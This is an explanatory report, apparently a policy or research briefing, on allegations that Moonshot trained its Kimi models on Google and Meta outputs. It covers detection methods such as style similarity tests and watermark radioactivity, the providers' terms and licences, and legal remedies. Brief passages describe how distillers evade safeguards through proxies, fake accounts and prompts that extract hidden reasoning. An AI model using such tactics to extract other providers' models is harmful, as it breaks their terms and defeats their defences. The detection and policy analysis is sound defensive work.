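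Anthropic also has an interest in arguing that distillers move to the least protected model, because this implies that every developer should adopt defences like Anthropic's, including rivals who would lose revenue and annoy their customers by doing so. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong. A developer that protects its own model keeps that model's reasoning out of competitors' training data whatever other developers do. But slowing Chinese developers as a group depends heavily on how well the other leading models are protected.

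Moonshot may also depend on models that no American company controls. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has improved its model through distillation, others can distil from that model instead. Kimi's weights are free to download, so Moonshot's Chinese rivals can already get anything Kimi may have learned from Claude or GPT-6 Astra without sending requests to an American company. Moonshot can learn from their open-weight models in the same way.

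## Can outsiders check whether Kimi was trained on Google or Meta outputs?

Outsiders can check this only partly. Anyone can test whether Kimi writes like Google's Gemini, and Google could look for traces of its watermark in Kimi, but a model can pick up both the style and the traces from ordinary web text. Firm proof would require Moonshot's training records or a match between a provider's private logs and the finished model. The main published tests cover Kimi models up to K3, which came out months before the reported switch to Google and Meta outputs.

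### When a model gives another company's name

Chatbots sometimes name a rival company when people ask who made them, which is only weak evidence that they were trained on that company's outputs. A language model continues "I am a language model made by" with whatever its training has made likely, and many web pages show ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini completing that sentence. A developer that pretrains on recent web pages will pick up many of these examples without querying anyone's model.

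Developers usually teach a model its correct name with examples in post-training. Those examples may not cover every language or unusual phrasing, so a model that gives the wrong name may only show that this training was incomplete. Giving the correct name doesn't rule out training on Gemini's outputs either, because a developer can replace every "Gemini" in the collected replies before training on them.

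Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude. If so, a reply from Moonshot's service that identified itself as Claude may in fact have come from Claude. Testers can rule this out by downloading Kimi's weights and running them on hardware they control, which is a sensible precaution for any test of Kimi's outputs.

### How a similarity test works

An investigator can learn more from comparing hundreds of replies than from one odd answer. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text. The investigator gives the same prompts to the suspected student model and several possible teacher models, then replaces every word in the replies with its part of speech. For example, "The old server failed" becomes "determiner, adjective, noun, verb." This removes most of the subject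 matter and leaves the sentence structure.

The test counts runs of three to five of these tags and averages the counts into a profile for each possible teacher. It drops the 15% of runs whose counts vary least between teachers, since those can't help tell the teachers apart. It then measures how far the student's replies are from each profile.

Raw distance can mislead, because some models write in a way that is close to everyone's. The test therefore compares the student's distance from a candidate with the other candidates' distances from it:

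Z = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

Suppose the student's distance is 0.28 from Claude and 0.30 from Gemini, while the other candidates average 0.30 from Claude and 0.40 from Gemini, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The student's scores are then −0.4 for Claude and −2 for Gemini, so it is unusually close only to Gemini, even though its distance from Claude is smaller. If the best score doesn't beat the second best by a set margin, the test is inconclusive.

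Jang and colleagues tried this on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek's R1 and trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning. The test identified R1 for all twelve. It also correctly found no sign of R1 in the two base models from before the distillation.

In a separate trial with nineteen small students, the test identified the right teacher for eighteen of those trained on math and fifteen of those trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, the test never wrongly identified another model as the teacher. But with only nineteen students, a true false-positive rate of up to about 15% could still produce no errors. The students also had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

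If the teacher, the model whose outputs were used for training, isn't among the candidates tested, the best possible result is no verdict. Adding several closely related models to the candidates sharply reduced the test's ability to identify the exact teacher, so it might point to Gemini without showing which version. Later training can also erase the traces a teacher leaves, and Jang and colleagues warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

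Shared mistakes are another possible clue. Two good models will agree on most correct answers anyway, but there are many ways to be wrong. If two models miss the same 300 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, and choose among those options at random, they would pick the same one about 100 times. Chance would not plausibly explain 180 matches, but a common source might, because an error on one popular web page can mislead both models.

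The basic weakness of similarity tests is that they can show that two models are alike more easily than they can show why. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls methods based on similar outputs "not always reliable" and develops a different approach.

### What the tests have found in Kimi

Kimi K3's prose closely resembles Claude's. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed the texts one at a time to five leading models and asked which model had written each, without offering a list of candidates. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for more than 97% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Each attributed at least 89% of Kimi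 K3's texts to Claude.

Earlier versions of Kimi were easier to recognise. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's to Moonshot, but none of K3's.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, and K3 came out in July, so Fable 5.2 may have named the most similar model in its training data. Only 51% of the texts it attributed to Anthropic were Anthropic's, largely because it also credited Claude with many texts by less familiar models.

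Desai and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most open models' texts, the detectors cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, but K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors cited Claude's dry wit in K3's texts, and Opus 5.5 also cited Claude's habit of ending where it began. These traits were much rarer in earlier Kimi models. Second, they ran a statistical analysis of style that didn't depend on the detectors' knowledge, and it showed the same shift.

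K3 therefore probably writes more like Claude than its predecessors did. This fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot collected millions of Claude's replies between May and July, but K3 could also have acquired the style from public datasets or from another company's model that had learned from Claude.

The study offers no sign of Google's influence. It attributed at most 11% of K3's texts to any company other than Anthropic, so Google's share must have been small. Yet the US security agencies say Moonshot was distilling Gemini models before K3. If they are right, the Gemini data may have been a small part of K3's training, or it may have affected skills that stories and opinion pieces don't reveal, such as coding.

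These results give investigators a baseline to compare with the next Kimi. According to the detectors, Gemini stacks adjectives, relies on clichés, invents named sources in news articles and mixes curly and straight quotation marks. If Kimi K4 has several of these traits and K3 didn't, investigators would have a reason to look further.

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a different method. They adapted one language model separately to each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Meta's Llama), then measured which version best predicted a given text. The method identified the teacher of every distilled model they tested whose teacher was known. In their hardest test, with unfamiliar subjects and newer model versions, it was right about 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

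Ko and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 was most like Claude in 85.2% of its texts. Kimi was not one of the five families in their comparison, so their method could only identify which of the five was nearest. K2.6 might be nearest to Claude and still have a recognisable style of its own, which would be consistent with Fable 5.2 attributing most of K2.6's texts to Moonshot. The result suggests that K2.6 was more like Claude than like Gemini or Llama, but it gives no evidence about Muse, Meta's newer family.

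Tool use is closer to what a distiller would want to copy. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared models working as agents and found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 82.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tool use. This was the highest score of any non-Anthropic model, and higher than the scores for some pairs of Claude models. In one customer-service task, both models first looked the customer up by email, which the task didn't require, while GPT-5 skipped that step. Sharing an unnecessary step is stronger evidence of distillation than sharing a required one, though similar training tasks could also produce it.

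The "Stolen Thoughts" study of August 2026 reported that a Kimi model behaved in ways consistent with training on US models' hidden reasoning. But one of its researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told the technology news site The Stack that "there's no proof".

### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text. It is better evidence than style because an unrelated model is very unlikely to reproduce the pattern by chance.

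In one common watermarking design, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at every step, then slightly favours green tokens when choosing the next one. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about 50% of ordinary text and clearly more of watermarked text.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's preference for certain tokens. The paper calls this effect radioactivity because the marked text contaminates the model that learns from it. Without a watermark, training on another model's text was difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions.

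The trace in a student can be very faint, so the test needs a lot of text. Suppose a student chooses green tokens 51% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, that is 510 instead of 500, which could easily be luck. In 100,000 tokens, it is 51,000 instead of 50,000. The standard deviation is about 158, so the excess is more than six standard deviations, and the odds of it happening by chance are less than one in a billion. (This assumes that the tokens are independent, so a real test has to discount repeated phrases.)

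A watermark can be detected even if only a small part of the student model's training data carries it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a p-value of 0.00001 when watermarked text made up no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data. A student that had never seen the watermarked text would produce a result at least this strong about once in 100,000 tests.

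A provider can also limit a fingerprint to one subject. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes one that appears only in answers to math word problems. When 50 of a student model's 1,000 training examples were math problems with the fingerprint, it appeared in 57 of 100 test answers, and 22 were enough for a positive result. It did not appear in answers on other subjects, or when the student had seen no fingerprinted examples. A provider could use this to fingerprint answers on the subjects that distillers ask about most.

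*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that student models acquired a watermark even when the teacher model only graded their work and they saw none of its text. The watermark was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

False positives remain possible. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) set its test to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, but the test flagged student models trained on unmarked text slightly more often than that. The paper recommends including such models as controls. For Kimi, the nearest equivalent would be other large models trained on much the same web pages.

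### Could Google use SynthID?

Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. In principle, Google could download Kimi, generate a few million tokens with it and look for SynthID's pattern, all without Moonshot's cooperation.

The test would work only if Google watermarks the replies that distillers collect, including those it sends through its API. It would also depend on what kind of text they collect. Anthropic has begun watermarking Claude's text too, and according to Android Authority, it warns that its watermark is hard to detect in short samples and weaker in factual passages, where there are fewer choices for the next word. Code and math probably have the same problem, because often only one next token is correct. A distiller who collected mainly code from Gemini might therefore collect very little of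 the watermark.

People have been posting Gemini's text online since 2024, so Moonshot could have collected watermarked text in an ordinary web crawl, and a sensitive enough test might detect the watermark in Kimi's output. A trace of SynthID would therefore show that Kimi had learned from Gemini's text, but not that Moonshot had queried Gemini. Google could distinguish the two cases by using a different watermark key for suspicious accounts. Text marked with that key would rarely appear on the public web, so finding its pattern in Kimi's output would be strong evidence that Moonshot had queried Gemini.

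Outsiders would still have to trust Google, since nobody can run the test without the key. Google could give the key to an independent laboratory. A positive result from that laboratory would be much more convincing than one announced by Google, which competes with Moonshot.

### Google's claim to recognise models distilled from Gemini

Google may already be able to identify models distilled from Gemini. 自由時報 (the Liberty Times) reported that the company can, but did not explain how.

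Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes spotting suspicious requests as they arrive and using defences that can "degrade student model performance". Google could not use either method to determine whether a finished model had learned from Gemini.

The newspaper may have confused recognising distillation with recognising distilled models. Google may also have an unpublished method, perhaps based on SynthID or on comparing writing styles. The claim deserves little confidence until Google says how often its method wrongly identifies a model as distilled. Google doesn't appear to have announced a result for Kimi.

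### Why open weights help

Kimi is easier to test than a closed model because investigators can keep a fixed copy and query it as often as they like. Moonshot can't block them, change the model during testing or filter its outputs. The main obstacle is the hardware needed to run such a large model.

Kimi's open weights also let an investigator see its token probabilities. An investigator looking for a watermark can check at each step whether green tokens are slightly more probable than they should be, which requires much less text than looking for the watermark in Kimi's outputs alone.

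An investigator can also compare successive versions of Kimi. If a new version predicts Gemini's replies better than the previous one did, but doesn't predict other companies' replies any better, the training in between might have included Gemini's outputs. The DistillDetect method works roughly this way. In math tests by Jang and colleagues, it identified the teacher of all twelve R1 descendants when it could compare them with the model from before the distillation, but of only three when the earlier model had already been distilled.

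Outsiders could try this now with K3 and K3.1 Pro, then repeat it with K3.1 Pro and any update built on it. The later comparison might miss Gemini's influence if K3.1 Pro already had it. Kimi K4 would be harder to check because Moonshot will presumably pretrain it from scratch, leaving no earlier version to compare it with unless the company also releases K4's base model.

### What request logs can add

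On their own, a provider's logs show access but not use. They become much more useful alongside open weights.

Google could compare replies it sent only to suspected accounts with similar replies it generated but never sent, measuring the probability Kimi assigns to each set. If Kimi consistently assigned higher probability to the sent replies, and Google had matched the two sets carefully, the most likely explanation would be that Kimi was trained on the sent replies. General web text couldn't easily account for the difference, because it should affect both sets equally.

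This would come closer to proof than any test of style, but it might fail even if Moonshot had used the replies. A model may retain little of a text that appeared only once among billions of training tokens, and Moonshot could have reworded the replies first. The test also depends on private logs, so Google would again need an independent examiner to convince others of the result.

Meta would have no record of Moonshot's requests if Moonshot ran an open-weight model such as Muse Glimmer on its own machines, because the requests would not reach Meta. A download log would show, at most, that somebody had obtained a freely available file. If Moonshot rented a hosted copy instead, the hosting company might have records, but Meta would not.

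An ordinary watermark wouldn't help either, because it is added by the software that chooses each token, and Moonshot would control that software. *WoE Wrote It?* instead places the mark in the model's weights, so it survives when someone else runs the model. Meta could use such a mark only if it had added one before releasing Muse Glimmer.

Muse Glimmer, like Kimi, has open weights, so outside investigators can download it, generate as much text as they want and see the probability it assigns to each token. This makes it easier to compare with Kimi than Gemini is. That comparison may be the only way for anyone outside Moonshot to check the claim about Meta.

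### Moonshot's own records

Moonshot could answer most of these questions from its files. Developers normally keep their training datasets, notes on where each came from, the programs that collected and filtered them, and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Bills from cloud companies or resellers would show what Moonshot had bought. For Muse Glimmer, the only record of the replies would be the logs of Moonshot's own machines.

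These files could show whether a particular Kimi model was trained on Google's or Meta's outputs. They might not show the source of all the training data, since a dataset bought from a reseller may not be labeled with the model that generated it.

Moonshot has no obvious reason to open its records to competitors, and if it did, an investigator would have to consider whether it had removed anything. Kimi's weights offer a partial check. If the records listed no Gemini data but Kimi carried a strong trace of a watermark that Google had put only in outputs sent to suspicious accounts, the records would probably be incomplete.

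## Do Google's and Meta's terms allow it?

Google and Meta both forbid customers from using their closed models to develop competing ones. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 come with a standard open-source licence without this ban. Reuters' source did not name the models, so it is unclear from the story whether Moonshot broke any terms.

### Gemini through Google's API

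A developer that wants to send Gemini millions of prompts would normally use the Gemini API, which first requires accepting Google's general API terms and a set of extra terms for Gemini. The extra terms, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March, prohibit customers from using services such as the Gemini API to "develop models that compete with the Services".

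Kimi competes with the Gemini API because Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own API to the same kinds of customer. The clause doesn't ban all training on Gemini's replies. For example, a shop could probably use them to train a small model to sort its own emails.

Google's ban covers any use of Gemini to develop a competitor, not just training on its text. Moonshot would also break it by having Gemini grade Kimi's answers during reinforcement learning, even if it never trained Kimi on Gemini's text. If Moonshot had only trained a small experimental model, it could argue that this model didn't compete with anything. But the argument would be weak if the experiment was meant to help decide what to train the next Kimi on.

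Google also forbids customers from trying to reverse engineer or copy any "component of the Services", and counts its models and their data as components. Tricking Gemini into revealing its hidden reasoning might well break this rule too. Google doesn't mention reasoning traces, though, and a distiller could argue that a trace isn't a "component".

The rules are stricter when Gemini uses Google Search to answer. Customers may not train any model on those answers, even one that doesn't compete with Google's. This would affect a developer that wanted to copy Gemini's abilities as a research agent, since such agents spend much of their time searching.

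Google does not claim to own what Gemini writes for its customers. The ban on competing models therefore binds the customer who agreed to it, but doesn't automatically bind everyone who later gets the text.

The same terms could make it harder to check Kimi against Google's logs. For paid use, Google keeps prompts and replies only for "a limited period of time", to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to meet legal requirements. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in 2027, Google may already have deleted the replies it sent in November 2026.

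### Google's consumer and cloud terms

A distiller could also collect replies through ordinary Gemini app accounts. According to Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*, the company's general Terms of Service apply to the services on the list, while most of its developer APIs have their own terms. Since May 2024, the general terms have included, as an example of abuse, using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine-learning models. This rule is broader than the API rule because it also covers models that don't compete with Google's.

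Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) once set a similarly broad rule, barring customers from using its generative AI services to develop any "machine learning models or related technology". By March 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developers only from building models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, its tool for trying out Gemini. The narrower rule lets paying developers build many models, but it has never exempted a company like Moonshot.

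The Gemini API terms don't govern direct use of Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini under another contract. Google Cloud's rules for preview models are particularly relevant, because Reuters' source spoke of Google's latest releases and Google often releases a model as a preview first. Google's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* allow customers to use previews only for evaluation and testing, and forbid them to use previews commercially or disclose the output to a third party. Training a commercial model would be hard to describe as evaluation and testing.

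Google exempts some models from its extra limits on previews when customers use them through its cloud platform for building agents. In April 2026, Google included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the exceptions. The rest of the customer's cloud contract still applies, so the exemption doesn't permit customers to distil those models.

### Can Moonshot use Gemini from China?

Google allows customers to use the Gemini API only in "an available region", and mainland China has long been missing from its list of those regions. Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, warns its users that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all limit where people can use their models. A Moonshot engineer who sent requests to the Gemini API from Beijing would therefore break Google's terms regardless of how the company used the replies.

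However, Google's regional rule restricts where someone uses the service, regardless of who owns the company. Anthropic goes further and refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Moonshot office in Singapore might use Gemini without breaking Google's regional rule, but it still couldn't use Gemini to develop Kimi.

The US security agencies accused Chinese developers of getting around regional limits. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, the agencies described requests that passed through cloud providers, services that resell many companies' models, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". A company that did this to reach Gemini from China could break both the regional rule and the ban on competing models.

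### Meta's closed models

Meta sells its closed Muse Spark models through the Meta Model API, whose terms are more explicit than Google's about distillation. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared the first version, dated 8 July 2026, with the version of 5 August.

In both versions, customers may not use outputs to "train, fine-tune, distill, or otherwise improve or create" a competing model without Meta's written permission. They also may not systematically collect outputs to build training datasets for competing models. If Moonshot began collecting Muse Spark's replies for such a dataset in November, it would have broken this second rule even before training anything on them.

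The August version is broader. It forbids customers from using the service or its outputs to improve a competing model, and from helping anyone else do so. It still lets them use Muse Spark "solely for evaluation, benchmarking, or quality assessment" of their own systems, so Moonshot could test Kimi against Muse Spark or use Muse Spark to rate Kimi's answers. But the exception would no longer apply if Moonshot used those ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, because it would then be using them to improve Kimi.

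Meta also tightened its regional rule in August. The July version restricted where customers could use the service and any products they built on it, and the August version restricts where they can use the outputs too. If Meta doesn't permit use in mainland China, an office in Singapore could break the terms just by sending Muse Spark's replies to Beijing. Google's regional rule covers access to the Gemini API and the applications built on it, but not what happens to the outputs afterwards.

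Meta has changed the terms several times since. According to ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services*, the September version bars customers from reselling access through model aggregators, API gateways or proxies without Meta's written permission. Meta revised the terms again on 2 and 9 October. It had been tightening the rules since July, so it probably kept the ban on distillation.

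The 2 October version added rules for customers who use Meta's models through an approved cloud platform. Meta doesn't receive these customers' prompts or the replies, although the platform can tell Meta who they are and how much they use. Distilling Muse Spark through such a platform would presumably still be against the rules, but Meta would be much less likely to notice, because it might see that a customer had bought a lot of tokens but not the prompts that would suggest distillation.

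One version of Muse Spark is also extremely cheap. Meta's *Models* describes a "contributor" tier, which gives customers a large discount if they let Meta train on their prompts and the replies. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a price of $0.20 per million output tokens. At that price, 46 billion tokens would cost $9,200, compared with $920,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who take the discount still can't use the model's outputs to train competing models.

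Meta has publicly defended distillation as a technique. According to Caixin Global, Meta signed a letter in July from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection. Meta's API terms already banned customers from distilling its models into competitors. The two positions may be compatible, because the letter called for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction, and a contract is one such measure.

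### Muse Glimmer and Gemma

Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released on 10 August, has very different terms. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that long predates language models. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the licensed work, including commercially. It doesn't mention a model's outputs and has no rule against competing with the licensor.

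Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on the work, or something derived from it, to include a copy of the licence, keep certain notices and mark the files they have changed. These conditions probably wouldn't apply to a Kimi model trained on Muse Glimmer's replies, because Kimi would contain none of Muse Glimmer's weights or code. Even if they did, Moonshot could easily meet them.

This is a deliberate change from Meta's older open-weight models, which had custom licences. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who runs the open-source organisation OpenUK, describing the new licence as truly open source and free of commercial restrictions. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

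Muse Glimmer also gives Moonshot a permitted way to learn indirectly from Meta's closed models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as distilled from Muse, and Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* suggests the teacher was probably Muse Spark. Moonshot can train Kimi on Muse Glimmer's replies, even though it can't train Kimi on Muse Spark's. Kimi would learn less this way, since a smaller model like Muse Glimmer won't have picked up everything its teacher could do.

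Meta may soon make that detour unnecessary. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta also plans an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta uses the same licence again, it would let Moonshot train on replies from a downloaded copy, but not on replies bought from Meta's API. Meta could still keep newer models closed, and its *Muse Spark 1.3* describes a later version that developers can already use.

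Google also released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so the same reasoning applies to it. Earlier Gemma models have a custom licence, under which a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative. Developers may make such a model, but if they distribute it, they must pass on Google's restrictions on harmful uses. A Kimi model trained this way on Gemma 3's outputs would need to carry those restrictions as well as Moonshot's own licence.

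These rules apply to weights that Moonshot has downloaded and runs itself. If it used a copy hosted by another company, it would also have to follow the host's terms. For example, Google has offered Gemma through the Gemini API, and the API's ban on developing competing models applies to the whole service. Moonshot could therefore be free to train on a Gemma model's replies when it runs the model itself, but not when it gets them through Google's API.

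If Moonshot used only Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, run on its own machines, this would be authorised distillation by the Frontier Model Forum's definition, and calling it adversarial would be wrong.

### How the Llama rule changed

Meta's licences for Llama, the open-weight models it released before Muse, show how much a company's position can change. The Llama 2 licence of July 2023 forbade using the model or its outputs to improve "any other large language model" except Llama 2 and its derivatives, even if that model didn't compete with Meta's. Meta kept the same rule for Llama 3 in April 2024.

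Three months later, Meta dropped the ban in its Llama 3.1 licence and extended an existing naming rule to cover outputs, according to Mitchell's line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). The Llama 3.1 licence allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model or make it available, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta kept this condition in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025).

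Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes a developer that uses Llama 3.1 to write synthetic data for pretraining its own model. The developer has to call the finished model something like "Llama Xxxx", even though it contains no part of Llama. If Moonshot trained Kimi K4 on outputs from Llama 4, it would have to release the model as "Llama Kimi K4". No Kimi model has had a name like that, so Moonshot has broken the licence if it trained any released model on outputs from Llama 3.1 or later, but there is no public evidence that it did.

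The condition applies only to models that a developer distributes or makes available, so Moonshot could train an internal model on Llama's outputs and give it any name. It also requires no payment and doesn't exclude competitors. But few companies would want to start their flagship model's name with a competitor's brand, so the condition might discourage Moonshot almost as effectively as a ban.

The FAQ describes the old rule for Llama 2 and 3 as a ban on training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the licences mention only large language models. They therefore differ on whether a developer could train an image classifier. The difference doesn't affect Kimi, which is a large language model.

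Llama's licence also has no regional limit that would exclude Moonshot. The Llama 3.2 licence grants rights worldwide, as long as the user complies with trade laws. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out need separate permission from Meta, but Moonshot was far smaller. Meta does restrict European companies' use of its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text and include Llama 4, but this restriction doesn't apply to Chinese companies.

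Moonshot probably had little reason to use Llama in late 2026. Llama 4 dates from April 2025, and Reuters' source spoke of Meta's latest releases, which are Muse models. Still, Meta's rules have changed between models, so old summaries of them may be wrong. Someone who read only one licence could conclude that Meta banned distillation of its open-weight models (from Llama 3's) or allowed it everywhere (from Muse Glimmer's).

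### The four routes

This table shows whether Moonshot could train Kimi on each kind of output without special permission, if it accepted the terms itself:

| Route | Is it allowed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Gemini model through the Gemini API | Barred | Google's ban on using the service to develop competing models |
| Closed Muse Spark model through Meta's API | Barred | Meta's ban on using outputs to train, fine-tune or distil competing models |
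| Downloaded open-weight Google model | Gemma 4: allowed. Earlier Gemma models: allowed on conditions | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4; Google's custom Gemma terms for earlier models |
| Downloaded open-weight Meta model | Muse Glimmer: allowed. Llama 3.1 to 4: allowed on conditions. Llama 2 and 3: barred | Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer; the rules on outputs in each Llama licence |

Anthropic's terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or resell the service. OpenAI also forbids customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, so switching from Claude or GPT to Gemini or Muse Spark would not have given Moonshot any extra permission.

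Such bans are common in the industry, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) questions whether they have much legal force.

### Outputs bought from someone else

Moonshot might also have bought its Google or Meta data from a company that had accepted the terms. If so, it matters whether Moonshot bought access to a model or a finished collection of a model's replies.

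If Moonshot bought access through a reseller, the reseller would pass Moonshot's prompts to Gemini or Muse Spark and send back the answers. Moonshot would then be using the service, even though the account belonged to someone else. A company accepts Meta's terms just by "accessing or using any part of the Services", so Meta could argue that the ban applies to Moonshot directly. Some resellers, such as Vercel, tell customers that their use of Muse Spark is subject to Meta's terms.

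If Moonshot instead bought a finished dataset, such as a proxy service's saved records of its customers' conversations with Gemini, it would be much harder to argue that Moonshot had broken a contract with Google. Moonshot would not have opened an account, sent a prompt or accepted Google's terms, and Google doesn't claim to own the text. Google might still have other legal claims.

The seller would be in a worse position. Google holds its customers responsible for the use of generated content "by anyone you share it with", so a seller can't avoid responsibility just because the buyer did the training. Meta's more specific rules forbid customers to use the service on behalf of a third party, to collect outputs systematically for training competing models, or to help someone else distil them. A company that sold Muse Spark transcripts to Moonshot for this purpose would probably break all three.

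Moonshot couldn't avoid responsibility simply by hiring someone to collect the data. Under Meta's terms, a company is the customer when someone uses the API on its behalf. If a contractor opened the accounts and sent prompts that Moonshot had written, Meta could treat Moonshot as bound by the terms. It is much less clear that Meta could do so if a seller had gathered the transcripts for its own reasons before Moonshot showed any interest.

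The licences for downloaded models are clearer. Anyone may generate a dataset with Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 and sell it, and the buyer may train a competing model on it. Datasets made with Llama are less straightforward because Meta's naming condition applies to licensees, and a buyer who never downloaded Llama or accepted its licence might not be a licensee.

### Which models did Moonshot use?

Reuters did not report which models Moonshot used. Its source referred to the companies' latest releases, but for Meta that could mean Muse Spark, which Moonshot is not allowed to distil, or Muse Glimmer, which it is allowed to distil. Google's recent releases also include both closed and open-weight models.

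If Moonshot used closed models through the companies' APIs, which seems more likely, it almost certainly broke their terms unless it had permission. Meta's terms allow for written permission, and Google could agree to an exception in a separate contract. Moonshot was negotiating with Google about hosting Kimi, but there is no sign that the talks covered training on Gemini's outputs, and Google would have little reason to let a competitor do that.

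## Can the companies or governments stop it by law?

Google and Meta could probably sue a company that distilled their closed models, but US courts have not settled how the law applies to distillation, and winning might bring little money. The US government could hurt Moonshot more by imposing sanctions. It threatened to do so in July 2026 but doesn't appear to have followed through.

As of early December, no US developer appears to have sued a Chinese one over distillation, more than nine months after Anthropic's first accusation. A developer that sued Moonshot might have to show Moonshot's lawyers how it recognises distillers, which OpenAI wouldn't explain even to reporters. They could also ask what the developer's own models had learned from competitors. According to Sokhansanj, whose analysis the Institute for Law and AI published in July, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had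 distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and added that AI companies generally distil one another.

### Breach of contract

Google and Meta both forbid customers from using their closed models to develop competing ones, so the most obvious claim is breach of contract. Google would have to show that Moonshot accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss.

Google may find it hard to prove that Moonshot accepted its terms. If Moonshot used accounts in other people's names, Google would need evidence that whoever opened them was working for Moonshot. If Moonshot bought transcripts from a reseller, it may never have accepted the terms.

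Google's general API terms have long required disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, California. If Google sued and Moonshot ignored the case, Google could win by default, but it would still have to collect the money. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced American ones only occasionally. But Moonshot has American customers, and in September it was negotiating to share revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A US court could order companies that owe Moonshot money to pay Google instead.

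The bigger difficulty is showing a loss, because a distiller that pays for its tokens brings Google revenue. Google would have to argue that its outputs made Kimi better and that Kimi then took business from Gemini. Suppose Moonshot sold $300 million of services in a year, 5% of those sales came from skills Kimi had learned from Gemini, and a fifth of that business would otherwise have gone to Google. Google would have lost $3 million in sales, and less than that in profit. Courts don't award damages based on guesses, and nobody outside Moonshot can say whether 5% is a reasonable figure.

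Copyright law could also defeat the claim. Contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to a private form of copyright. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying lyrics from its site, which its terms forbade. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius in 2022 because it was in effect trying to enforce copyrights it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley see a similar problem with AI companies' terms of use, and think bans on developing competing models are especially vulnerable. Other US courts have been more willing to enforce such terms, so Google might still win in California.

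### Copyright and patents

Copyright is little help, because US law protects only works with enough human authorship. Nobody at Google writes Gemini's replies, and any human creativity in them would come from whoever wrote the prompts, in this case Moonshot or its contractors. Google also doesn't claim to own the replies. Copyright may protect the software that runs Gemini, but a distiller never sees that software and so can't copy it.

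Sokhansanj rules out copyright for these reasons and also considers patents a poor fit, because training on a model's replies doesn't by itself copy a patented method. The leading US developers haven't claimed that it does.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner sue someone who acquires it by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation, which would cover fake accounts, but not reverse engineering.

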